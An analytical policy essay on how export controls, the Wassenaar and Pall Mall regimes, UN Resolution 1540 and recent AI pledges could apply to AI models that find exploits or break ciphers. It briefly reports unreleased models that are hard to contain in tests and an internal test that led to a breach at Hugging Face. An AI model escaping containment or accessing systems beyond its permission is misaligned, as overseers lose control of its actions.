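The Dutch government demanded an export licence for a scientific paper on bird flu. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, found that a few mutations let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US government had funded the research, and its biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journal *Science* leave out the details others would need to repeat it. The board could only advise, and it reversed its recommendation in March 2012 after seeing a revised paper.

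The Dutch government had a stronger power because EU export rules control technology for producing certain pathogens, including this virus. Officials decided that sending the paper to an American journal would be an export. Fouchier at first said he would publish without a licence, then applied for one under protest. The government granted it on 27 April 2012, and *Science* published the paper in June.

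Erasmus went to court to establish that Fouchier had not needed a licence. The EU rules exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain, but in September 2013 the district court in Haarlem held that neither exemption applied. It reasoned that Fouchier had a practical aim, to make the virus airborne, and that his paper went beyond what others had published. In 2015, an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the judgment on procedural grounds, without deciding whether he had needed a licence.

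The legal question is therefore still open, and it could affect AI companies in Europe. The EU's control list also includes systems designed to defeat encryption and technology for developing them. European academics regularly publish attacks on ciphers, apparently without applying for licences. But on the Haarlem court's reasoning, a company that set a model to break a particular cipher might need a licence before sending the method to a journal outside the EU, because the work would have a practical aim and a new finding would not yet be in the public domain.

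American export rules restrict publication less. Under the EAR, an author who intends a manuscript to be public can generally send it to a foreign journal without a licence, so Anthropic could probably submit a paper on its findings. The company might need a licence to sell the same method privately to a foreign customer, since the American control list also covers technology for defeating encryption. BIS could have sent another is-informed letter like the one it sent in June, but the companies' American employees could have continued the research.

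The bird flu dispute also led to a voluntary pause. In January 2012, Fouchier and 38 other flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. It probably held because few laboratories could do the work and most of them relied on public funding. The leading AI companies are an even smaller group, but they compete fiercely and do not depend on government grants.

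### How Congress could compel a pause

Congress could pass a law letting the government order a pause. The law would be easier to defend in court if it restricted research instead of publication, because judges usually treat experiments as conduct rather than speech. The pathogen rules already forbid some experiments without permission, and a similar law could require a permit to use a frontier model to develop attacks on widely used ciphers. AI companies would reply that mathematics is largely thinking and writing, even when done with a computer. This objection is reasonable, and no court has settled how far it applies.

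The law would need careful wording. A ban on "cryptographic research" would stop people who design better ciphers, and even a narrower ban on looking for weaknesses would stop the people who test new standards. Companies should also get a prompt decision and an early hearing before a judge, which the export rules in Bernstein's case did not guarantee.

A duty to report would be simpler. Congress could require a company that found a serious weakness in a widely used cipher to tell the government within three days, secure the finding, and wait a limited time before publishing. The waiting period would still be a prior restraint, but the other two duties would raise fewer free-speech problems. The government might owe compensation if it revealed a company's method, since the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. Reports should go to NIST or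 another civilian agency as well as the NSA, so that the NSA does not decide alone how long a flaw stays open.

Anthropic and OpenAI had no duty to report their findings but did so, and the NSA knew whom to ask for a pause largely because of those reports. If a graduate student had found the same weakness with a downloaded model and told nobody, the NSA would have had no reason to contact the student. In the United States, the student could probably have posted the method online immediately without breaking the law.

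## Commercial hacking tools: the Wassenaar controls and the Pall Mall Process

If the student sold a hacking tool to a foreign government instead of posting a method online, export law might well apply. Many countries require a licence to export certain tools for breaking into phones and computers. They adopted these rules largely because of spyware companies, which develop such tools and sell them to governments. These companies are the closest existing parallel to an AI company with a model like Claude Mythos, which can also find and exploit software flaws.

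### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

The rules come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states have agreed to control exports of the weapons and sensitive technologies on shared lists. It dates from 1996 and replaced a Cold War system for keeping Western technology from the Soviet bloc. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists the members, which include the United States, Britain, Japan, India, Russia and every EU country except Cyprus. China and Israel are not members, though Israel applies the control lists through its own law.

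Wassenaar members keep a munitions list for weapons and a dual-use list for items with both civil and military uses. They decide by consensus, as NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* notes, and usually update the lists each December. Each state must then write the changes into its own law, and Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that each state alone decides whether to allow a particular export. The Arrangement places no duties on companies, so a company that sells spyware without permission can break only national laws, such as those of Italy or the United States.

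States can therefore apply the same control years apart. The members agreed a control on hacking tools in December 2013. The EU brought it into force at the end of 2014, but the United States did not until March 2022. For seven years, an Italian company needed a licence under this control and an American competitor did not, although US encryption rules covered some of the same products.

### What the 2013 control covers

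Britain and France proposed the control after campaigners showed that repressive governments were using Western products to spy on dissidents. The control depends on a definition of "intrusion software". The software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective measures, such as a sandbox that confines a program. It must also either extract or alter data, or change how a program runs so that it carries out external instructions. Spyware on a phone usually meets both conditions, as do many exploits, which are pieces of code that use a flaw to take over a program.

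The control covers products that companies build to work with intrusion software, as Just Security pointed out, but not intrusion software itself. In the 2013 version, entry 4.A.5 covered systems and equipment specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. Entry 4.D.4 covered software for the same purposes, and entry 4.E.1.c covered technology, meaning technical information, for developing intrusion software.

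In a typical spyware sale, these entries require a licence for the server that infects the victim's phone and the console from which police officers read the messages, but not for the program installed on the phone, which is intrusion software. Access Now, a digital rights group, gave the example of infection systems tightly integrated with a vendor's remote-access software.

The Wassenaar controls sensibly exclude intrusion software itself. Otherwise, a journalist would have needed an export licence to fly abroad with an infected phone, and an antivirus company would have needed one to send a sample to a foreign colleague.

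### Why security researchers objected

Researchers worried most about the technology entry. Someone who finds a flaw in a foreign company's software often has to explain how to exploit it before the company will take it seriously. That explanation is arguably technology for developing intrusion software, even if the researcher only wants the company to fix the flaw. Security firms had a similar problem because they test clients' defences with tools that generate and deliver exploits.

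In May 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2015) proposed a rule to apply the control in the United States. It would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, and the technology it described as controlled included private research into software flaws and how to exploit them. BIS also planned to refuse most applications for products that used zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

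BIS received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google said it might need thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of licences for its ordinary security work. That autumn, Hewlett-Packard was unsure how Japan's version of the control applied, so it withdrew from a Tokyo hacking contest that awards researchers prizes for demonstrating new exploits. BIS dropped its proposal, and the US government went back to the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate the text.

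The members published a new version in December 2017. It narrowed the entries for systems and software by replacing "operation" and "communication" with "command and control", a phrase that describes an attacker's server better than a security firm's testing tool. It also excluded products that only deliver software updates with the owner's permission.

The most important change was to the technology entry, which no longer requires a licence for sharing technical information for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The first covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair, and analysing it with them. The second covers exchanging the information needed to deal with an attack. A researcher can now send a working method of exploiting a flaw to the software's maker in Germany without a licence, but may still need one to sell the same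 method to a German intelligence agency.

These exemptions matter for reporting the flaws that Anthropic and its partners found with Mythos. Many maintainers of open-source software live abroad, and a report is much easier to act on if it includes exploitation details. Under the 2013 text, Anthropic might have needed a licence to send some of its most useful reports.

The United States eventually adopted the 2017 text with a broad exception for ordinary security work. The exception lets companies send most listed products to private customers in friendly countries without a licence, unless they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the product to break into a system without its owner's permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) covers how the rule treats disclosure and incident response.

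### Would the control cover an AI model?

The American software entry, 4D004, covers programs "specially designed" or modified to generate intrusion software, deliver it, or direct it once it is running, according to a table by the law firm Akin Gump (2022). A model that writes exploits generates intrusion software, but it is harder to determine whether its developer specially designed or modified it for that purpose.

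The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) does not define "specially designed", which appears without the quotation marks the list puts around defined terms, so each state has to interpret the phrase. Under the US definition, an item is specially designed if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the function named in the list entry. Software is exempt if its maker developed it for general purposes and can show this with records from the time.

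Under this definition, the entry probably does not cover a general-purpose model, because the abilities that let it exploit a flaw also let it write a website or correct a spreadsheet. Howard Lutnick did not cite the hacking-tool entries when he restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, even though a listed item would have given him a firmer legal basis. He was in a hurry, so this is weak evidence about the law, but it suggests that officials did not see the entries as an obvious fit.

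An ordinary AI model could become subject to the Wassenaar controls if a developer trained it further on thousands of exploits so that it could write better ones for a customer, because the entry covers software "modified" for this purpose as well as software designed for it. A start-up would probably also need a licence to export a product that connected an ordinary model to a system for delivering exploits and controlling infected machines.

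Mythos 5 comes closer to being controlled because it shares an underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. BIS could argue that Anthropic modified the model for generating exploits by removing the filters that blocked them. Anthropic could reply that removing a filter doesn't give the model any new ability, and that its partners use the model to defend their own systems. Anthropic's reply seems stronger, but no court has considered the question.

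The control therefore depends more on a developer's purpose than on how dangerous the model is. A company could need a licence for a mediocre model built for hacking, but might not need one for a general-purpose model that is much better at hacking. Focusing on purpose made sense for older software, because a rule based on ability alone would have covered compilers and debuggers, which attackers use every day. It works badly for AI models, because their strongest hacking abilities may come from general improvements in coding and reasoning.

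Publishing software also takes it outside the Wassenaar controls, which exclude software in the public domain, much as the former US control excluded published model weights. Anyone can download the free version of Metasploit, a popular tool for testing defences, so it needs no licence even though it generates and delivers exploits. An open-weight model trained specifically for hacking would probably be treated the same way.

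The control is harder to apply to remote access than to a sale of software. Spyware vendors have usually installed servers on their customers' premises, so equipment and software crossed a border. A foreign customer of an AI company may receive only a model's answers. EU law counts making software or technology available electronically to someone outside the EU as an export. But a person who sends questions to a model does not obtain its software, and BIS long took a similar view of cloud services.

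A model's answers can still contain controlled technology. If a model explained step by step how to build a new exploit, the explanation might fall under the technology entry. If it produced only the finished exploit, the customer would have received intrusion software, which the members deliberately left out of the controls in 2013.

| What the holder provides to a foreign customer | Does the Wassenaar control cover it? |
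|---|---|
| A server that controls infected phones | Yes |
| A private explanation of how to develop a new exploit | Probably |
| The same explanation, sent to the software's maker for a repair | No |
| A finished exploit with no explanation | Probably not |
| Weights of a general-purpose model that is good at hacking | Probably not |
| Unpublished weights that the holder modified to generate exploits | Probably |
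| An account on a general-purpose model | Probably not, though some answers might be technology |

### Hacking Team and the limits of a licence

Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold spyware called Remote Control System to police forces and intelligence agencies. In late 2014, Italian officials, citing human rights, required it to get an export licence, but they relented after the company lobbied them. In 2015 they gave it a global licence, which let it sell to many countries without a separate application for each. They revoked this licence in March 2016, and the company then had to apply country by country for sales outside the EU.

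By then, a leak had already spread Hacking Team's tools far more widely than its sales had. In July 2015, a hacker published about 400 gigabytes of the company's files, including source code and exploits for unpatched flaws. Criminals added some of the exploits to their own tools within days. Italian officials had been deciding which governments could buy the spyware, but export licensing did little to make the company protect it from theft.

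Losing its global licence did not require Hacking Team to give up its code or its engineers' knowledge. In 2019, another Italian security company bought the struggling business, reportedly for one euro, and renamed it Memento Labs. In October 2025, the Russian security company Kaspersky linked a new Memento product to attacks on organisations in Russia and Belarus. Memento's chief executive acknowledged that the spyware was Memento's and blamed a government customer for using an outdated version.

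The weights of a failing AI start-up could change hands in the same way, and a buyer in the same country would need no export licence.

### NSO Group and the effects of a blacklist

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells spyware called Pegasus that can infect a phone without its owner clicking on anything. Israel's defence ministry licenses its exports. Recorded Future's *From Pegasus to Pall Mall* reports that investigators found Pegasus on devices belonging to family members and associates of Jamal Khashoggi, a journalist whom Saudi agents murdered in 2018. NSO has denied that its technology was connected to the killing. Amnesty International's *Morocco* (2026) reports that Morocco bought from NSO and Hacking Team and used spyware against journalists and human rights defenders. Morocco denies spying on its citizens in this way.

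A licence depends on the judgment of the issuing government, which may have other priorities. Israel could approve a Pegasus sale to improve relations with the buyer. The licences probably kept NSO from selling to some of Israel's enemies, but they did not reliably protect the people whom NSO's approved customers wanted to watch.

In November 2021, the United States put NSO on BIS's Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to send it American goods, software or technology, which BIS would normally refuse. NSO could keep Pegasus and sell it to governments outside the United States. But the listing frightened lenders and customers when the company was already heavily in debt. In 2022, the American defence company L3Harris dropped a plan to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected.

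An American investment group bought a controlling stake in NSO in October 2025 for tens of millions of dollars. NSO said its headquarters and main operations would stay in Israel, under Israeli supervision. The blacklist had therefore badly damaged the company without removing its hacking capability, and it may also have lowered the price for a buyer who hoped to restore NSO's reputation in Washington.

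Other vendors have moved instead. Tal Dilian, a former Israeli intelligence officer, ran a spyware business from Cyprus until 2019, when police investigated a van he had shown off as a mobile surveillance station. His company, Intellexa, then operated largely from Greece. The Greek government later admitted licensing exports of the company's Predator spyware to Madagascar. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) describes a market of 435 entities in 42 countries, so a vendor that loses one licence may already have a sister company elsewhere.

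A company that trains frontier models would find it harder to move abroad, because it needs large data centres and a steady supply of American chips. A small holder with a finished model or a list of software flaws could leave much more easily. Sending the weights or technical information abroad might count as a controlled export if the country's rules covered them, but the authorities could act only if someone noticed the transfer.

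### The UN norm on malicious tools

Export lists bind only companies in states that adopt them, but every UN member has accepted a broader, voluntary commitment. In 2015, a group of experts from 20 governments agreed on 11 norms for state behavior in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on all states to follow them. Under norm 13(i), states should seek to prevent the spread of malicious digital tools and techniques. Under other norms, states should support the reporting of software flaws and should not knowingly let their territory be used for wrongful cyberattacks.

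The norm's main advantage is that China, Russia and Israel have accepted it, along with the Wassenaar members. But a state can follow it in almost any way it likes, and no UN body can penalise one that does nothing. The norm also does not define a malicious tool. A general-purpose model can repair a software flaw as well as exploit one, unlike a spyware server, which has few innocent uses, so a government could reasonably say that the norm does not apply to such a model.

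### The Pall Mall code for states

Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to put this general commitment into practice in the market for "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities". Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*, describes this as an umbrella term for spyware, software vulnerabilities, hackers-for-hire and related technologies. According to British intelligence, about 100 countries have bought such capabilities.

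The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), which came out of a conference in Paris that April, is voluntary and non-binding. Supporting states say they will consider the risk of repression before they license an export, and limit each licence to a specific user and a lawful purpose. They also plan to vet the companies they buy from, keep irresponsible vendors out of government contracts, and sanction or prosecute people who profit from abuse. Under the code, independent bodies such as courts should review how governments use the tools.

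Several provisions go beyond exports. One asks states to explore defining which entities may "import, purchase, hold, offer, sell, rent and use" these capabilities. Because the list includes "hold", a state that followed this advice fully would have a possession rule. But the provision mainly concerns government purchasing, and supporters are only asked to explore the idea "as appropriate". Other provisions ask governments to encourage private developers to secure their systems against leaks, discourage former government hackers from selling their skills irresponsibly, and share good practice so that vendors have less reason to relocate.

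By late April 2025, 25 states had backed the code, including the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Latvia and Belgium joined later that year. Israel and India, which have companies in this market, did not join, nor did China or Russia. Alexandra Paulus, a researcher at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, told Panagiotopoulos that Spain's absence was striking. Barcelona has attracted several companies that develop exploits and spyware, some with Israeli founders.

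Paulus sees some value in a small group focused on a narrow problem, and says that drafting the code started new debates inside governments. But the code has no way to hold a state to account, and she doubts that governments would accept one, because many consider these tools important to their security. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a law professor and former UN human rights expert, objects more fundamentally that the code encourages spyware by treating its use as normal. She is right that it leaves a lot of room to decide what "responsible" use means, though its supporters could reply that governments were buying spyware anyway.

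Amirfar (2026), in *Tackling Spyware Abuse*, argues that states should work toward a binding and enforceable framework. Such a framework would give a private company a clearer duty if states wrote it into their own laws, but it would probably attract fewer supporters than the voluntary code, at least at first.

### The industry guidelines of November 2026

On 11 November 2026, 14 governments endorsed guidelines for the companies themselves. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that 43 countries had sent representatives to the conference. *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware*, from the Greek news site Dnews, lists the 14, which include Britain, France, the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan. Only 12 of the earlier code's 27 supporters endorsed the guidelines, as two of the signatories, the Bahamas and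 Costa Rica, had not backed the code.

Ireland, Hungary and Greece were among the 15 that did not sign. Panagiotopoulos had said that Ireland hosted parts of spyware companies and that serious abuses had occurred in Hungary and Greece. Martin found no clear explanation for the missing signatures.

Under the guidelines, companies should check their customers' identity and ultimate ownership, forbid resale without approval, and monitor how customers use the product. Companies should stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. The guidelines also cover suppliers, resellers and investors. No company faces a penalty for ignoring the guidelines, though governments could make compliance a condition of a contract or an export licence.

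*Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) reports that several advocates wanted more. Natalia Krapiva of Access Now said civil society groups had asked for mandatory technical kill switches, which would let a vendor disable a product after selling it. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, saw good momentum but said there was no coherent way to track what countries were doing about either document.

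An AI company that offers access to its model already has something close to a kill switch, because it can close a customer's account, but it would have no such control over copies of the weights it sold. Anthropic's vetting and monitoring of Mythos customers would probably already satisfy many of the guidelines.

### What the two forums have done about AI

Neither forum had adopted a specific control on AI models by the end of November 2026. The changes that Wassenaar's chair announced in December 2025 concerned lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and other physical goods. Wassenaar's members were due to meet again in Vienna in December 2026.

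Any new entry would need Russia's agreement, which has become hard to get. The European Commission (2025) attributed the difficulty of reaching decisions to Russia's behaviour since it invaded Ukraine. EU members bypassed this problem in 2025 by committing to control additional items, which the Commission then added to the EU's own list. Like-minded states could agree a control on model weights in the same way, but it would be hard to make effective without the United States, which deleted its own control on weights in November.

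In their 2025 code, the Pall Mall governments acknowledge that AI is likely to make hacking tools more widely available and harder to regulate. Starks reports that AI was a key topic at the November 2026 meetings, and the French foreign ministry promised further work on the questions it raises. So far, though, the documents mostly discuss how AI will change the market for hacking tools, and do not explain when a general-purpose model becomes one.

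The term "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities" is broad enough to include a model a company sells for finding and exploiting flaws. It is a weaker fit for a model a company keeps in-house, because there are no customers to vet or sales to stop. The code's advice on securing systems against leaks would still be relevant to such a company, as it would have been to Hacking Team.

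## Resolution 1540 and the Paris Call: what states have promised about private holders

The UN norm on malicious tools is a non-binding call for states to act. By contrast, UN Security Council Resolution 1540, passed in April 2004, obliges every UN member to outlaw private possession of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to control the materials for making them. No other international rule deals so directly with private parties. AI has no equivalent, only voluntary promises by states and companies.

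The Council was worried about traders as well as terrorists. Earlier that year Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, had confessed to selling nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea through a network of private suppliers. The main weapons treaties dealt mostly with states and barely covered private suppliers, such as a factory owner in Malaysia. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) notes that the vote was unanimous and that the resolution is legally binding because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace. The resolution does not authorise force against a state that ignores it.

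### What states must prohibit and secure

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* requires each state to pass and enforce laws that prohibit any "non-State actor" from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, and people who assist or finance them. The resolution regulates possession, which is rare in international law.

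Resolution 1540 defines a non-State actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The definition has no threshold for size or revenue, so it covers both Anthropic and a student with a laptop. A company that does weapons work for its government probably acts under lawful authority only while doing that work.

States must also control "related materials", the ingredients, equipment and technology used to make such weapons. To comply, they have to account for these items, secure them "in production, use, storage or transport", guard them physically and police their borders, as well as control exports.

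All these duties fall on states. A company cannot breach Resolution 1540 itself, only the national laws that put it into effect. Someone who used an AI model to develop a biological weapon would be committing the offence. National law would determine whether the model's developer had "assisted", and it usually requires prosecutors to show that the developer knew what the user was doing. A company that had merely overestimated its safeguards would probably not be guilty.

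### When an AI model could count as related material

A company might train a model that can guide a biologist through making a dangerous virus, and keep it in-house. If the model meets the three conditions in Resolution 1540's definition of "related materials", the company's government must make sure that someone accounts for it and secures it.

The item must be material, equipment or technology. Model weights are probably technology, which is how BIS classified them in 2025.

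To count as related materials, the model must also be something that "could be used" to design, develop, produce or use a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. This test is easy to meet, and the model would meet it even if most of its users were designing vaccines. By contrast, the resolution's definition of "means of delivery" covers only missiles and other unmanned systems "specially designed" for the purpose. That phrase keeps most general-purpose models outside the Wassenaar controls on hacking tools, but it does not appear in the definition of related materials.

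The model does not meet the remaining condition, that "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" cover the item or a national control list include it. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention do not mention AI models. The Australia Group, in which more than 40 governments coordinate export controls on chemical and biological items, does not list them either. Its closest entry, from 2021, covers software for machines that assemble DNA, if the software can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. A specialised biology program supplied with such a machine might qualify, but a general language model would not.

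Until November 2026, the weights of the largest models arguably met this condition too, because the American control list included them. BIS then deleted that entry, which removed the easiest argument for treating the weights as related material. Even before the deletion, other governments could have replied that an American listing created no duty for them, because the definition refers to "national control lists" without specifying whose. Each state is probably bound only by its own list, since the resolution leaves states to develop lists "when necessary".

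A model's output may count as related material under Resolution 1540 even if the model itself does not. Australia Group members control technology for producing the pathogens on their lists, so unpublished instructions for making one of those pathogens could qualify. Instructions already in the public domain probably would not be controlled.

| Item | Could it help to make or use a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon? | Is it on a relevant list? | Is it related material? |
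|---|---|---|---|
| Plague bacteria | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights of a model that helps to make viruses | Yes | No | No, unless a state lists them |
| The model's unpublished instructions for making a listed pathogen | Yes | Probably, as technology | Probably |
| A server that controls infected phones | No | Yes, Wassenaar's | No |
| A method for breaking a widely used cipher | No | Possibly, Wassenaar's | No |

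Hacking and code-breaking tools therefore fall outside the definition for the opposite reason from the biology model. Some are already on a control list, but they are not for making or using the weapons the resolution covers. A hacker could use them to steal a bomb design or take over a missile, but on such a broad reading an ordinary laptop would also meet this part of the definition.

Any state could bring a dangerous biology model under Resolution 1540 by adding it to its national control list. This would create a duty to secure the model even if the company never released or exported it. No US federal statute currently creates such a duty. The state would still decide what level of security was "appropriate", so the duty might be weak.

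No national list could extend Resolution 1540 to the cryptographic findings of late 2026, or to a model like Claude Mythos on the basis of its hacking ability. The Security Council would have to pass a new resolution, which any of its five permanent members could veto. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Other governments might also object. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, recorded complaints during the 2004 negotiations that the Council was acting as a legislature. Some states also feared that the resolution would legitimise the weapons of countries that already had them.

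### How well states have carried out the resolution

The resolution set up a committee and asked every state to send it a first report within six months. By March 2022, more than 17 years after that deadline, 185 of the UN's 193 members had reported, most recently Mozambique, according to the committee's chair in a United Nations record.

That is a high proportion, but a report is only a government's own account of its laws. A state can report a law against possessing nerve agents even if it has no one who can detect them. In 2022 the committee completed its latest comprehensive review of how states were implementing the resolution. Its chair told the United Nations that its work that year consisted of two formal meetings, five informal ones and 29 outreach events. The committee has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone. Chatham House warned at the outset that the resolution's effect would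 depend largely on whether the committee and supportive states could get it implemented worldwide.

The next comprehensive review of Resolution 1540 is due by the end of 2027. In 2016 the Council called on states to take account of "rapid advances in science and technology" when they implement the resolution, so a government could reasonably raise AI models at the review. It would not need a new resolution to propose a common control-list entry for models that help to make pathogens.

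### The Seoul commitments and the White House accord

Since 2024, companies and governments have made or proposed five main sets of international or industry-wide promises about AI itself. None legally binds a holder or its state.

| Promise | Who has made it | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Nobody with formal authority |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies and President Trump | Auditors working with the companies |
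| Paris Call, November 2026 | At first six states and ten companies | Outside experts, with the companies' cooperation |
| UN risk framework, proposed | Nobody yet | "Independent and credible oversight", not yet defined |
| Manchester Compact, proposed | Nobody yet | Independent experts, not yet chosen |

At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to assess their frontier models for serious harms and to set thresholds at which the risks would be "intolerable". According to The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network*, they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate those risks. Because the promise covers development, it applies even to a model that nobody outside the company uses. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Zhipu AI, the Chinese company now called Z.ai.

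The companies were supposed to publish their thresholds before a February 2025 summit in Paris. METR found that 12 of the 20 companies that had signed by then had published safety policies that year. The 12 included most of the leading American developers.

It is much harder to tell whether any company has kept the promise to stop, because each chose its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has crossed them. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have described unreleased models that are hard to contain in tests. On a strict reading, a company with such a model should perhaps have stopped developing it, but an outsider would struggle to prove a breach.

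The one-page White House accord of 29 September 2026 is titled in full "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and make a committee of independent directors responsible for getting problems fixed. The accord sets no thresholds.

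The monitoring covers training as well as deployment. It should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The accord therefore deals with in-house models more directly than most of the frontier AI laws do. An auditor under the accord could have looked at the internal test that led to the breach at Hugging Face.

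But the accord does not specify who picks the auditors or what standards they should apply, and it has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". He also said he would name someone to oversee it and suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over the whole enterprise (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The White House task force's deadline of 31 December for hiring auditors has since made one of the four steps more definite.

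AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion piece, argues that the companies committed to things they already did, and to less than they had publicly demanded that month. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so, AI Central expects that the six signatories would comply at almost no cost, while smaller competitors and open-weight developers would bear the full cost. The concern is fair for the board committee, since a ten-person start-up may have no independent directors. It is less persuasive for monitoring a model for hacking during training, which any company with such a model ought to do.

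### What the Paris Call adds

On 9 November 2026, President Macron of France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists the first signatories. The states were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society organisations also signed.

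BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. The American treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended the meeting. A Haber's list includes none of those three leaders' countries, but Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* counts Japan among the first endorsers. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had signed both the White House accord and the original Paris Call. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed just the White House accord.

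ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the promises, based on a statement from Macron's office. Developers undertake to:

- tell the public about their models' capabilities, limits and known risks
- help qualified independent experts to evaluate the models
- have a way of shutting the models down
- strengthen their internal oversight

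The evaluations should focus particularly on hacking, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and on loss of control. Signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a shared public repository. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

The whistleblower channels may help most with models that companies keep to themselves. An employee with a safe official channel could give a government details that a newspaper can't check. But American companies keep their strongest models mostly in the United States, which has not signed, so a Canadian or French channel would mainly reach their overseas staff.

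Signatories also promised to strengthen early warnings about serious incidents, including hacking and loss of control. The cryptographic findings would have been a good test of this promise. Anthropic and OpenAI reported them to the US government, but the signatories had not yet created a secure international channel for such warnings. They have agreed only to study whether to set up a dedicated mechanism. Even with one, the companies might have hesitated to tell several governments about a flaw that each could use to spy on the others.

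Nobody can enforce the Paris Call's commitments. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* notes that the Call has no sanctions or mandatory deadlines and gives no international authority the power to order a shutdown. Developers keep operational control of the checks and can argue that deeper access would expose trade secrets or weaknesses.

Support has grown, at least among governments. Two weeks after the signing, Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He also argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to gain market access. If the EU adopted that idea, a promise that companies can now break with little consequence would become a condition of doing business there.

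### The UN and British proposals

Macron was speaking to a summit in Barbados on 23 November, where António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked states to develop a "multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes him as wanting the framework to have independent and credible oversight. By the close of the summit, he was asking states only to "begin discussions". Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

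Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* reports that the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. But the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said it was not a treaty or a regulation. According to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, it would give countries a structure for building their own safety systems. Companies would have no new duties unless their governments chose to create them.

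Many governments would start with very little capacity. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* cites UN figures showing that high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Help with testing and emergencies could benefit a country such as Barbados more than another declaration would, but it would do little to restrain a company in San Francisco.

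In a more ambitious proposal, 20 countries, including Germany, Norway and South Africa, suggested in September that UN members look into creating an international institution for AI, according to Karadeglija. It would set standards, help verify that developers met them, and bring governments together when a model's abilities passed certain thresholds. Gill said in November that 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call led by Norway and Finland, apparently the same proposal. Such an institution would need to know what a company's unreleased models could do, which most national regulators do not yet know.

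Britain wants an agreement among the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the leaders' summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* lists its four principles: humans should be able to control AI systems and intervene, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should assess how companies manage those risks, and the public should benefit.

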